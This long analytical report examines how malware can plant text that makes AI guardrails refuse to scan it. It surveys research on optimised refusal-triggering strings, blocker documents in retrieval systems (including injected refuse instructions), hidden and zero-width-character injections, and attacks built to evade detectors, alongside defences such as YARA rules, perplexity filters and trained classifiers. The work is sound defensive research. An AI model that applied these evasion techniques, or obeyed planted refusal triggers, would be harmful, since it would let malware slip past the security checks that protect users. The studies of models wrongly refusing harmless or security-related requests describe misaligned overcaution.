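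In the study, just 54 patterns of wording covered 95% of the confirmed passages, and the most common pattern accounted for 3,504 of them. People who plant text evidently copy each other a great deal, although the search method exaggerates this because it could find only familiar phrases. Even so, a short list of signature rules would have caught thousands of cases. Those rules would have been accurate at finding text written for AI systems but poor at identifying attackers.

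### Source code that provokes refusals

Web pages and security articles are usually easy to tell apart from software packages, so a package scanner could ignore them. Harmless trigger text inside ordinary source code would be a more serious problem. In *Acoda*, Rao, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose a tool that adds such text for developers who fear that AI systems will analyse and copy their code. It alters a program so that a language model refuses to analyse it or misunderstands it, while the program keeps working.

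Acoda has eight ways of altering a program. Four are meant to cause a refusal: comments warning that the code is dangerous, alarming variable names, alarming function names, and insecure code placed where it will never run. The other four are meant to mislead the model about what the program does or to cut its answer short. The tool first applies each method separately and tests the results on three language models. It keeps the most effective versions, adds another method to each, and repeats the process once, so that a finished program combines three methods.

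Rao and colleagues tested this on 100 short Python programs, asking models to restore each altered program to a readable form. DeepSeek-Coder refused 70% of the time and CodeLlama 84%, compared with 26% and 21% when Acoda chose its methods at random. CodeGemma never refused, which the researchers attribute to weak safety training. Acoda had used these three models to develop its alterations. Among models it had not used, GPT-4o refused in more than 40% of cases, while a larger DeepSeek model identified and removed at least one piece of inserted attack code.

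The models date from 2023 to 2025, and the researchers counted an answer as a refusal even if the model only said the task was too difficult. The percentages therefore don't measure how often a current AI scanner would refuse to check such a program. The results still show that honest developers could have both a reason and a tool for putting trigger text in their code.

Acoda does little to hide its changes. Every finished program in the experiment contained the warning comments, and the changes roughly doubled the length of the code. Rao and colleagues leave it to future work to make them harder for human analysts and conventional tools to notice. A defender could probably write a rule that recognised Acoda's output today. But the rule would only identify the tool, which both malware authors and companies protecting their products can use.

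If Acoda became popular, the second premise would fail for the kind of file where it now seems strongest. In the invented collection of packages, the share of matches that are malicious would fall to about 5% if only 1,000 harmless developers used such a tool. This may not happen soon, because many developers want AI assistants to work on their code, and customers who scan software before installing it would see a refusal or a warning. A company could keep using AI assistants on its own code by altering only the copies it sells, but its customers would still see the refusal or warning.

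### The precedent of packed programs

Packing, a way to disguise a program's code, has already lost much of its value to security companies as evidence of malware. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a small routine that restores the original when someone runs it. Malware authors use packers because the packed file no longer contains the code that a signature would match, but honest companies also use them to protect their code from copying and to enforce licences.

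*When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined three years of files from a security company's customers. At least 75% of the malicious programs were packed, but so were up to 50% of the harmless ones, depending on the period. The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1.5 at its lowest. An earlier study it cites, of 3 million downloads in 2014, found known packers in 58% of malicious files and 54% of harmless ones, a ratio of only 1.07. If 1 file in 1,000 is malicious, finding a known packer in a file raises the chance that it is malicious from 0.1% to 0.107%.

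Antivirus products nevertheless treated packing as strong evidence. The researchers took 613 harmless programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10, packed them with a commercial packer called Themida, and uploaded them to VirusTotal. More than ten products flagged 564 of them as malicious.

They then tested six products that use machine learning to judge files without running them. For each of several packers, they submitted 6,000 harmless and 6,000 malicious programs. When the programs were packed with PELock, for example, one product flagged 81.5% of the harmless ones and 81.7% of the malicious ones. The two rates were similarly close for the other products and packers. An alarm from any of these products on a packed program had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it was almost no evidence of whether the program was malicious.

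Aghakhani and colleagues traced part of the problem to the examples these products learn from. They trained a classifier on harmless programs packed with one set of packers and malicious programs packed with another. It learned to recognise the packers, then labelled anything packed with the first set harmless and anything packed with the second malicious, whatever the program did. Such mistakes can spread because researchers often use VirusTotal verdicts to label training files for new classifiers. A harmless packed program that existing products flag then becomes an example of malware for the next classifier.

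AI scanners could repeat this mistake with trigger text. Nearly all the published examples in software packages come from malware, so a classifier trained on them would learn to treat the text as a sign of malware. It would perform well on tests made from the same examples, but it would also flag a company that had used Acoda, or a developer whose project removes trigger text from web pages.

Trigger text is still much better evidence of malware than packing, because no legitimate industry depends on it yet. A specific feature can also remain good evidence after the general one has become useless. The 2014 study found that more than half of the 69 packers it identified appeared in both malicious and harmless software, but a few, including NSPack and Molebox, appeared only in malware. Similarly, if harmless programs begin to carry warnings meant to keep AI systems away, a rule that flags every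 such warning will lose its value, but a rule that flags a request to build a nuclear weapon above code that downloads and installs another program may still work.

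## Can text that trips a guardrail be made to look ordinary?

The first premise is that another detector can find whatever a guardrail reacts to. This premise is strongest when the detector is a copy of the guardrail, because trigger text that the copy missed would not stop the scanner either.

But a copy makes a poor detector because it also flags harmless files. If it flagged 0.05% of harmless packages, the rate at which Anthropic's guardrail flagged production traffic, it would flag about 500 harmless packages in the hypothetical collection of a million, along with the 50 malicious ones. Only about 9% of the flagged packages would be malicious.

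Cohen and Fetterman hope that a simple rule or a human reader can tell text that trips a guardrail apart from harmless material. That is possible only if the guardrail reacts to something that people and other programs can also detect.

### Harmless wording that models learn to refuse

Guardrails learn from examples and can learn the wrong features. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests from a collection used for safety training and had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent while keeping everything else. A request for help stealing documents from a locked filing cabinet became a question about retrieving them legally. They then took a copy of Llama 3 that had no safety training and trained it to refuse the original requests.

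The model refused 4% of the harmless versions before this training and 71% after it, even though the training also included harmless requests with helpful answers. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless versions so loosely that several details were lost, the model still refused 45%. A question about a filing cabinet would not match a list of banned words, and few people would find it suspicious.

This supports the objection to the first premise, but the model was small and its training was crude. In another test, the same kind of training produced a model that refused 96% of school maths problems, a fault that any developer would notice before release. That figure fell to 1% when Xue and colleagues used harmless versions of the harmful requests as the training examples to be answered helpfully. Developers can therefore remove many of these triggers if they look for them.

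### Short strings that block most requests

Zhang and colleagues, who studied how attackers could exploit false positives, searched for ordinary-looking text that trips a guardrail. Their program started with an openly harmful request and replaced or deleted tokens step by step. It scored each version on how strongly it pushed the guardrail towards the answer "unsafe", how short it was, and how far its meaning had moved from the original request. The attacker wants all three, but these aims conflict because the harmful meaning is what initially sets off the guardrail.

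The conflict was mild. The guardrail already blocked most harmless requests when the program added the original harmful request to them, and the search mainly made that added text shorter and more obscure. An earlier search method, which optimized only for effectiveness, produced strings averaging 179 characters against Llama Guard 3, compared with 40 for the new method.

The researchers also limited which words the program could use. The table shows the share of harmless requests that each guardrail blocked when the string was at the end of the request, and the string's average length in characters. Vicuna is a chat model trained to refuse some requests, and the other three guardrails are separate classifiers.

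| Guardrail | Any characters | English words only | English words, excluding a list of toxic words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 96.3% (42) | 93.1% (49) | 81.3% (55) |
| Llama Guard 2 | 97.2% (35) | 97.3% (31) | 97.8% (55) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% (40) | 97.4% (30) | 97.6% (49) |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 99.9% (28) | 98.8% (29) | 98.1% (35) |

Strings of about 30 characters made Llama Guard 3 block over 97% of requests. Excluding toxic words made the strings longer but hardly less effective, except against the oldest guardrail. A signature based on words about weapons would miss these strings. But they were still jumbles of unrelated words and fragments, so a person who noticed one would probably wonder why it was there.

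Several results suggest that this attack would be harder to use in malware. The search needed the guardrail's internal parameters, which are public for Llama Guard but not for most commercial systems. Without them, the attack blocked less than 16% of requests to GPT-4o, and strings made for Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7%. The attack also worked best on short requests. The longest in the study were about 3,000 characters, and the Hades file was about 5.4 megabytes. When the string was placed at a random position instead of the end, the share of requests blocked using the strictest word list fell from 97.6% to 81.8% on Llama Guard 3, and from 81.3% to 39.3% on the original Llama Guard. Even if a malware author puts the string at the end of the file, the scanner may add text after it.

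Zhang and colleagues tried two defences from research on jailbreaks. One randomly changes a few characters in the request to try to stop an optimised string from working. The other adds protective text optimised to counteract the attack. Both made the attack less successful, but they left the guardrail catching fewer than 30% of harmful requests and blocking more than 10% of harmless ones. Both defences try to keep the guardrail from misfiring. Just finding the string is an easier task, and the study did not test any method for that.

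The text could look entirely ordinary in one case, where an attacker tampers with a model's training to teach it to refuse whenever it sees a chosen sentence. Researchers did this with 20 training examples and a polite, unremarkable sentence. GPT-3.5 then refused 78% of the harmless requests that contained the sentence, and GPT-4o refused 12.5%. Nothing about such a sentence would alert another detector, so this is a clear exception to the first premise. But the attack requires access to the defender's model, which someone who only uploads a package doesn't have.

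### Blocker documents

Many AI systems answer questions by searching a collection of documents and giving the most relevant ones to a language model, a design known as retrieval-augmented generation. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) studies attacks that add a single "blocker" document to the collection to stop the system from answering a particular question. A business owner might do this to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary.

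Each blocker began with the question, so the search almost always found it. The researchers produced the rest of the blocker's text in three ways. The first was a plain instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse. For the second, they asked GPT-4 to write a short passage that would lead a model to refuse. For the third, a program started with 50 exclamation marks and repeatedly replaced one token at random, keeping the change that brought the system's answer closest to a refusal. The program needed only to send the system questions and receive its replies.

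The table shows how often each kind of blocker stopped a system that had previously answered the question. The third column gives an example from Llama-2-7B with questions answerable from Wikipedia, where the researchers were trying to make the system refuse on safety grounds.

| Rest of the blocker | Success across all models and set-ups | Success in one example | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to refuse | 5% to 90% | 84% | Normal |
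| Passage written by GPT-4 | 1% to 53% | 29% | Normal |
| Optimised string | 28% to 73% | 72% | High |

These figures overstate the effect on guardrails, because Shafran and colleagues counted any failure to answer, and many systems replied that they didn't know. Safety training still seemed to matter. Among the small models they compared, Llama-2-7B had the best overall score on a public safety benchmark and was the easiest to block.

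### Perplexity

The last column of the table refers to a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model reads the text from the beginning and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × [log p(token 1) + log p(token 2, given token 1) + … + log p(token n, given all earlier tokens)])

Perplexity equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a phrase probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, or about 2.8. If a nonsense word with a probability of 1 in 10,000 replaces the last token, the product falls to 1/160,000 and the perplexity rises to 20.

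A perplexity filter flags text whose perplexity is above a threshold. Shafran and colleagues measured the perplexity of about 680 optimised blockers and 250 ordinary documents. The blockers averaged 290.64 and the ordinary documents 15.93, and a randomly chosen blocker scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary document about 95% of the time. The researchers concluded that their optimised blockers were easy to detect. The other two kinds of blocker read like normal text, so a perplexity filter would not single them out. But one contains an open instruction to refuse, which a person or an injection filter can recognise, and the other was much less effective.

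Zhang's strings would probably score high too if a filter examined them alone, but averaging over a long file can hide them. If 10 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, appear among 990 tokens with a perplexity of 5, the whole file scores only 5.4. A defender can solve this by scoring short passages separately, since the 10 tokens alone would score 10,000.

Filtering is harder for program code because many harmless packages contain scrambled strings, access keys and tables of numbers, to which a language model also assigns low probability. The ordinary documents in the blocker study came from Wikipedia, where nonsense is rare. A filter that works there could raise so many false alarms on packages that a match would be weak evidence of an attack.

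High perplexity also comes from the way the attacker searches for a string, and a different search might avoid it. Researchers had a similar experience with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) examined ten detection methods and found that properties researchers had considered intrinsic to adversarial examples were not.

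### Planted requests for forbidden help

*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tests MutedRAG, an attack on retrieval systems that closely resembles GuardBreaker. MutedRAG plants documents containing a plainly harmful request, surrounded by instructions to attend to it instead of the user's question. On one collection of questions, GPT-3.5 refused 94.7% of those it had previously answered, and GPT-4 refused 79.3%. On the other two, GPT-4 refused only about 25%.

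Some common defences failed. Rewording the user's question slightly raised the attack's success rate against GPT-3.5, to 97.1%, and giving the model more documents also helped the attacker. A filter that removed exact duplicates caught nothing because each planted document began with a different question. But the surrounding sentences followed the same pattern in every document, so a rule that matched one of them could easily have found the documents.

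Measuring perplexity exposed MutedRAG. Suo and colleagues suggest this was because the user's question and the harmful request were joined clumsily, and that a language model could join them more smoothly. GuardBreaker's comment had no such join. A plain request for help building a nuclear weapon is normal English, so a perplexity filter might well miss it, but a rule that looks for mentions of nuclear weapons would find it at once.

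Nonsense strings can avoid every forbidden word, but they can't look like normal writing. If a defender filters for both forbidden words and unnatural text, the attacker has to write fluent text on an innocent subject that still triggers the guardrail.

### Fluent text and newer models

The models in these three studies date from 2023 and 2024, and the older attacks are much less effective now. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, repeated them on nine newer models. Against GPT-5.2, on questions answerable from Wikipedia, Shafran's optimised blockers succeeded 21.5% of the time. That fell to 5.0% when a filter removed documents that looked like prompt injection. MutedRAG succeeded 5.6% of the time without the filter and never with it.

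Fluent passages written by a language model were the weakest kind of blocker in 2024, but they stopped the newer GPT-5.2 more often than the optimised strings or the planted harmful requests did. PoisonedRAG, from which Shafran and colleagues took the idea of having a language model write the blocker, stopped GPT-5.2 in 42.8% of cases without the filter and 28.7% with it. The comparison may be unfair, because PoisonedRAG normally plants five documents for each question.

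Li and colleagues then built an attack called TabooRAG for this purpose. A language model writes a document about the subject of the user's question and includes an invented reason why discussing it would be harmful or forbidden. If the question asks for someone's identity, for example, the document might describe a court order protecting it. The document contains no instruction and no request for forbidden help. After filtering, TabooRAG's success rate was 67.3% higher, in relative terms, than the average of the best earlier attack in each setting.

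The attacker doesn't need access to the target model, because companies train their models to refuse similar things, so a document that stops one will often stop another. But Zhang's strings rarely worked on a model from a different family. Meaningful text seems to transfer between guardrails better than nonsense does, which helps the attacker but also gives a second model a good chance of detecting the content that triggered the first.

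TabooRAG is the best evidence against the first premise, since its documents could pass for ordinary ones in a collection of news or legal records. But they still have to contain a claim that something is dangerous or restricted, and how odd that looks depends on the setting. A court order, for example, would look strange in tidy-dates, the invented package for formatting dates.

Fluent text can also stop a guardrail from reaching a decision. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied guardrails that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. Text resembling a safety analysis made these guardrails produce 13 to 63 times as many tokens as usual, and filters that checked the text beforehand missed it. If a token limit cuts off the reasoning, the guardrail returns no verdict, and the text gets through if the pipeline allows items without a verdict by default.

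### Weapons text and malware-like functions in code

A malware author has to place trigger text among code, where a model may treat it differently. Guzmán Lorenzo (2026), in *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, tested this in March and April 2026, mainly on Claude Opus 4.6. The test program drew a network of points that attract and repel each other. Guzmán Lorenzo added false comments, legal threats, text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and combinations of these to the program, without changing how it ran. In all 7 tests, the model identified the additions as dead code or prompt injection, and they did not affect its analysis.

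This is encouraging for defenders, but each of the 7 tests was a single exploratory run, and the same person designed the tests and judged the answers. Cohen's tests in June suggest the opposite, because Claude's guardrail blocked the Shai-Hulud file in every set-up. Those tests used different planted text and possibly different models. The two sets of results are also compatible, because a separate classifier can cut off an answer in which the model has correctly recognised the trick.

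Functions that behaved like malware had a stronger effect than inert text. They assembled stolen passwords, ransom notes and lists of software flaws. When this code was readable, Opus 4.6 refused to help in 3 of 3 runs, and so did the smaller Haiku 4.5. A suspicious name alone was not enough. The model identified as harmless a function that was named for stealing passwords but only calculated a distance.

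An attacker gains little by using malicious functions to trigger a refusal, because ordinary malware scanners look for the same behaviour. In one test with realistic malicious functions in partly scrambled code, the model refused to read further but classified the whole file as malware, which is the verdict the attacker wanted to prevent. When Guzmán Lorenzo scrambled the functions completely, the model stopped refusing and decoded them. This was also a single run, but it fits the strongest form of the first premise, since hiding the trigger stopped it from working.

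The user's request can also contribute to a refusal. Given a file with misleading variable names but no malware, Opus 4.6 refused in 5 of 5 runs when the request presented the task as security work, and in 1 of 5 when the request gave a practical reason. Guzmán Lorenzo counted refusals by searching the answers for words such as "malware" and "compromised". A helpful security report might also contain those words, but a manual check of ten answers agreed with the count. If the effect is real, an AI scanner's own instructions could bring the model close to refusing, so an attacker would need to add less to trigger a refusal.

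The model kept the misleading names when it reconstructed scrambled code in all 12 runs, including 9 in which it was told to check them.

### How different an attack has to be

The experiments show what particular attackers and filters have achieved, whereas probability theory sets a limit on all of them. Let P(A) be the probability that a planted text belongs to some set of texts A, and Q(A) the probability that a harmless text of the same kind does. The statistical distance between the two is

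distance = the largest value of P(A) − Q(A) for any set A

The total variation distance between attacks and harmless texts is the largest possible difference between the fraction of attacks and the fraction of harmless texts that fall in the same set. A detector that looks only at the text flags one such set, so its detection rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than this distance, however much computing power it uses. If the distance is 0.1 and a detector flags 1% of harmless texts, it can catch at most 11% of attacks.

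Defenders usually take this limit as bad news, because an attacker who imitates harmless text closely enough can make the distance small. But trigger text also has to make the guardrail fire, which restricts how small the attacker can make the distance. If the guardrail fires on 97% of planted texts and 1% of harmless ones, the distance must be at least 0.96, so a good detector exists, though it may be no simpler than the guardrail itself.

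The attacker can escape this limit by hiding among harmless files that often set off the guardrail. The 2024 models that Campbell and colleagues tested refused about a third of legitimate prompts about malware analysis. If some kind of harmless file had the same effect, an attacker could copy the style and content of those files exactly, which would reduce the distance to zero, and still stop the scanner a third of the time. That might be enough for someone who publishes many packages. It would not work for a package like tidy-dates, because harmless date-formatting packages hardly ever set off a guardrail.

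### Detecting a manipulated input

Suppose an attacker slightly alters an input, by at most ε, and a detector labels the original correctly and either labels the altered input correctly or rejects it. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that labels inputs correctly, without rejecting any, for alterations up to ε/2.

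When the detector rejects an altered input, the new classifier searches everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the original is within that distance. Whatever it finds is at most ε from the original, so the detector labels it correctly. The search could take impossibly long, so the classifier is impractical, but it shows that reliable detection is about as hard as reliable classification, which researchers had tried for years to achieve with limited success. Tramèr applied the theorem to 14 published detectors and found that 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed.

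In the theorem, a rejection is a success for the defender. In a pipeline that fails open, a rejection is what the attacker wants, so the theorem doesn't apply directly. It is more applicable if the pipeline holds every rejected file for another check. The proof also covers only alterations up to a fixed size, while a malware author can add as much text as the file format allows.

The result is more relevant to a defender trying to distinguish real requests for a weapon from harmless text altered to set off the guardrail. A detector that did this reliably would make possible a guardrail that such alterations couldn't fool, which would be a major advance. Malware scanning doesn't require that distinction, because either kind of text is out of place in, say, a package that formats dates.

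### Filters weaker than the model

A detector can be accurate but too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit on fast filters that check prompts before they reach a language model. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

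The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computing time to solve. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with the solution to a puzzle, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in the apparently random word choices of an innocent prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and read the instruction, but the filter does not. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe, and that the model looks for them. Ball and colleagues designed their model to look for them and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived.

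The theorem concerns an attacker who wants to get past the filter. An attacker who wants to trigger the guardrail gains nothing from this method if the guardrail is a fast external filter, because a filter that can't detect the harmful instruction won't react to it. The theorem is a greater threat to a defender who uses a simple, low-compute rule to find text that makes a large model refuse. In principle, the large model could decode the instruction and refuse, while the rule would classify the text as ordinary prose. None of the recorded attacks of 2025 and 2026 did anything like this, and such an attack would work only on a model that decodes hidden messages without being asked. The defender could still find the text by running the large model on every file, but that would use the compute the rule was meant to save.

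## How scanners look for planted text

The third premise requires a method that can find planted text without being stopped by a guardrail. The simplest methods detect only wording that someone has already seen. The most flexible can detect an attack nobody has described, but they rely on language models, which may have guardrails of their own.

### Pattern rules

An exact-string search checks whether a file contains an exact piece of text. A pattern rule can also accept alternative words, specify where they must occur and combine several clues. Malware analysts often write such rules for YARA, a free tool that reports which files match them.

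Suppose that attackers open tidy-dates, the invented package that steals passwords, with a comment asking any robot reading the file for a soup recipe. An analyst who has seen one copy might write this rule:

```
rule soup_comment
{
    strings:
        $address = /robot (reading|checking) this file/ nocase
        $request = "soup recipe" nocase
        $unpack  = "eval("
    condition:
        $address in (0..4000) and $request and $unpack
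}
```

The first pattern accepts either "reading" or "checking", and "nocase" makes YARA ignore capitalization. The third pattern is a JavaScript command that runs text as code. The condition requires all three patterns, with the first near the start of the file.

| File | Address near the start | Request | Code command | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tidy-dates with the comment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Match |
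| The same file, asking for "a recipe for soup" | Yes | No | Yes | Missed attack |
| A harmless cooking program | No | Yes | Yes | No match |
| An article that quotes the comment but no code | Yes | Yes | No | No match |
| An article that quotes the comment and the code | Yes | Yes | Yes | False positive |

Searching for phrases takes little computing power. Khodayari and colleagues decided that trained detectors and perplexity filters needed too much computing power for their survey of the web, so they used an algorithm that looks for all their phrases in a single pass through each page.

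A pattern rule has no guardrail, so it handles a comment about weapons the same way as any other comment. In *MARS*, Choi (2026) tested how planted instructions affected several ways of judging programs. The fixed rules' verdicts didn't change. In one set-up, a language model listed a program's suspicious features and a formula scored them. With the instructions added, Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 28 of the 44 malicious programs it had flagged without them in this set-up. Two other models missed 5 of the 75 and none of the 64 they had flagged.

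But the fixed rules initially flagged only 34% of the malicious programs in that test, and none after Choi removed the features they depended on. In a larger set, they missed all 298 malicious Linux programs, mainly because nobody had written rules for that kind of file. Choi's rules looked for malware rather than planted text, but a rule for planted text can also detect only what its author expected.

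Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes pages that the security company Forcepoint found by searching for four phrases, such as "If you are an LLM". Sewani recommends separating attacks from articles about them by checking whether the text is hidden and whether it gives an order or quotes one.

The easiest way to defeat a phrase rule is to reword the text. Malware authors have reason to do this, but site owners who face no filter have little reason to, and few people on the web seem to bother. Khodayari and colleagues looked up archived copies of the pages where they had confirmed prompt injections, and 66% of the copies from a year earlier already contained one.

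These surveys searched for instructions to AI systems, so they reveal little about trigger text. One exception is a page among Sewani's ten, which had a hidden comment containing what appears to be Claude's test string and a request for a generic refusal. Sewani took the string for an imitation of an internal Anthropic code. None of the four search phrases would have matched the string, so the search probably found the page because of the instructions around it. Unit 42 classifies 8.1% of the attacks it observed as attempts to make an AI system refuse a page. It lists triggering safety filters as one method but doesn't report how many attackers used it. Google, which also searched for instructions, found 32% more malicious prompt injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

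### Text in the wrong place

To write a placement check, a defender needs to know how a type of file is normally laid out, but not what wording the attacker will use. In source code, a parser can separate the comments from the working code. A second program can then flag comments that are unusually long, or that address a reader and ask for something. The 99 lines at the top of the Hades file and GuardBreaker's request for help with a nuclear weapon would both stand out.

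On the web, planted text can stand out because it is in the wrong place. Before a server sends a page, it sends headers, short technical fields that browsers don't display. Of the 15,387 prompt injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, 7,887 were in headers, mostly in a non-standard field called X-AI. The researchers reviewed matches elsewhere but accepted every header match automatically, because standard headers have no reason to contain such phrases. The location was good evidence that someone had written the text for a machine, but much weaker evidence of malice, since most of the people who wrote it were site operators.

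None of these studies measured how many harmless packages a placement check would flag. Code often has long comments containing licences, tutorials and, increasingly, notes to AI coding assistants. An attacker can also move the text somewhere prose is normal, such as a help page or an error message. A check limited to comments would have missed both Skynet and the imitation ESLint package, because their messages were in text strings in the code.

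Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) recommends deleting comments before a model reads the code. That would have kept the planted text in Hades and GuardBreaker from reaching the guardrail. It would also have removed text that could identify the attack, unless the scanner had searched the comments first or kept a copy. Deletion doesn't work for text stored as program data, because the malware may be stored there too, as it was in Hades, where it was a long list of character codes.

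### Hidden text and invisible characters

People who plant text on web pages often hide it from visitors, for example by making it white on a white background or placing it behind a picture. A scanner can detect this by loading the page in a browser and comparing the text on the screen with the text the page contains. Khodayari and colleagues found that visitors could not see 87% of the confirmed prompt injections, including those in headers. Of those in ordinary page elements, 2,703 were hidden and 236 were visible. The rest had disappeared by the time of the check or were on pages that would not load.

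In a different sample, from Unit 42, plain visible text was the most common method, at 37.8%. A check for hidden text would have missed those cases.

Harmless pages also contain hidden text, such as menus that open on a click and descriptions for blind people who use screen readers. Both surveys started from pages with planted text, so they can't show what share of all hidden text is planted. A defender needs that figure to judge how strongly a match suggests planted text.

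Some attackers alter characters to hide planted text from scanners. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no width. Unit 42 describes a scam advertisement in which the attacker put these between the letters of planted commands, so that a phrase search would fail but a language model could still read the words. The attacker also replaced some letters with identical-looking ones from other alphabets. The page contained 24 attempts to get the scam past an AI reviewer.

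A scanner can remove the invisible characters and replace the look-alikes with standard letters before it applies its pattern rules. It can also treat them as signs of planted text, so an attacker who uses them to avoid a phrase rule gives the scanner something else to detect. Zero-width characters have legitimate uses in emoji and in languages such as Persian, but neither they nor Cyrillic letters belong inside an English word.

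None of this helps against an attacker who leaves the text visible. The comments in Hades and GuardBreaker were in plain text, probably because the attackers expected a machine to read the file before any person did.

### Trained detectors

A trained detector is usually a small language model that developers have trained on many examples of prompt injection and harmless text. It scores each new text and flags those above a threshold. The defender doesn't need to know the attacker's wording, but the training examples need to resemble the texts the detector will scan.

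Liu (2026) compared 15 such detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On*. Two of the test collections, AgentDojo and τ-bench, simulate AI assistants that use tools to handle banking, travel bookings, shop orders and similar tasks. Liu ran the correct tool calls without any attack, which produced results known to be harmless, then repeated them with planted instructions. A third collection, BIPIA, contains emails, tables and programming answers.

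The table shows six of the detectors. The first two columns of figures give the share of harmless tool results each detector flagged at its standard threshold. The last three give the share of attacks each caught when Liu set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless items.

| Detector | Harmless flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless flagged, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench | Attacks caught, BIPIA |
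|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 0.0% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard was the best detector on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo, where it gave the highest possible score to a message confirming a password change. Liu traced this to its training data, which included 1,116 full examples from BIPIA. The training data also included most of the attack instructions that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts rather than inside tool results. PIGuard caught 52.1% of those instructions and 55.8% of the ones it hadn't been trained on, so training on the instructions didn't help when the surrounding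 text was different.

That is a problem for anyone who wants to use these detectors on malware, because Liu's tests didn't include software packages. But Shire and Kim (2026) report in *PIDS-Bench* that one detector caught nearly all attacks in other kinds of text and only 43.5% of those in text related to programming.

Shire and Kim also tested detectors on harmless text about security. One detector had an F1 score above 0.98 on ordinary test data but flagged about a third of the harmless security texts taken from public collections. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect. For the three detectors that Shire and Kim trained themselves, no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging 10% or less of these public texts. More training on harmless look-alikes nearly eliminated false alarms on texts written for the benchmark but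 left most of those on the public texts. Shire and Kim chose the texts to provoke false alarms, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower.

In the hypothetical collection of a million packages, even a false positive rate of 1% would mean about 10,000 false alarms. Horizon-Labs flagged none of the 339 harmless AgentDojo results, but that sample is too small to rule out a rate of nearly 1%.

Long files make this worse. Many of these detectors read 512 tokens at a time, and some ignore everything after the first 512, so an attacker could evade those by putting the text further down. Others split the input into passages and use the highest score. At four characters per token, the 5.4-megabyte Hades file would make about 2,600 passages. If 1% of harmless passages set off the detector, a harmless file of that size would produce about 26 false alarms.

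Liu tested planted instructions, as did Shire and Kim, but neither study tested text meant to trigger a guardrail. A detector might recognise the Hades comment because it contained a claim that the AI system's safety rules were suspended, which is typical of prompt injection. GuardBreaker's comment contained only a request. The closest match to it in Liu's tests is a group of BIPIA attacks containing requests for unrelated, harmless tasks. PIGuard caught 93% of these, but the next best detector caught 39% and the others at most 20%. A classifier trained to recognise dangerous subjects would probably do better on GuardBreaker, but it would essentially be another copy of the guardrail.

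### Attacks designed against a detector

The tests by Liu and by Shire and Kim used fixed collections of attacks that were not written to defeat the detectors being tested. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) designed attacks to defeat 12 published defences, including four detectors. The planted instructions evaded detection and took effect more than 90% of the time against Protect AI's detector, Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard. People in an open competition also defeated all four detectors. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary business messages, so a detector strict enough to flag them would also flag much harmless text.

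These attackers could see how the detector scored each attempt. Someone who uploads a malicious package usually can't see the defender's scores, but can download most of the detectors Liu tested and practise on them. Liu therefore treats the detection rates in the table as upper limits.

The attacks that Nasr and colleagues tested were also less constrained than trigger text. They had to make a model carry out an instruction while looking harmless to a detector. Trigger text has to look dangerous to one classifier and harmless to another, which is harder if the two classifiers respond to similar features. None of these studies tested whether text can do both. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, who account for most of the recorded cases.

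### Asking a model

The most flexible method is to ask a language model whether a file tries to manipulate its reader. The defender has to word the question well but doesn't need a list of phrases or training examples.

Liu tried this with two small open models, giving each the user's request along with the tool result. At a false positive rate of 1%, the models caught between 54% and 78% of the attacks on AgentDojo and τ-bench, fewer than the best of the trained detectors. Newer and larger models also struggle with false alarms. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested models on web pages. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest false positive rate of the leading models, at 3.8% to 4.8%, and an F1 score of about 0.85. A much smaller detector trained for the task had an F1 score between 0.93 and 0.98, but it flagged up to 7.4% of harmless pages in some formats.

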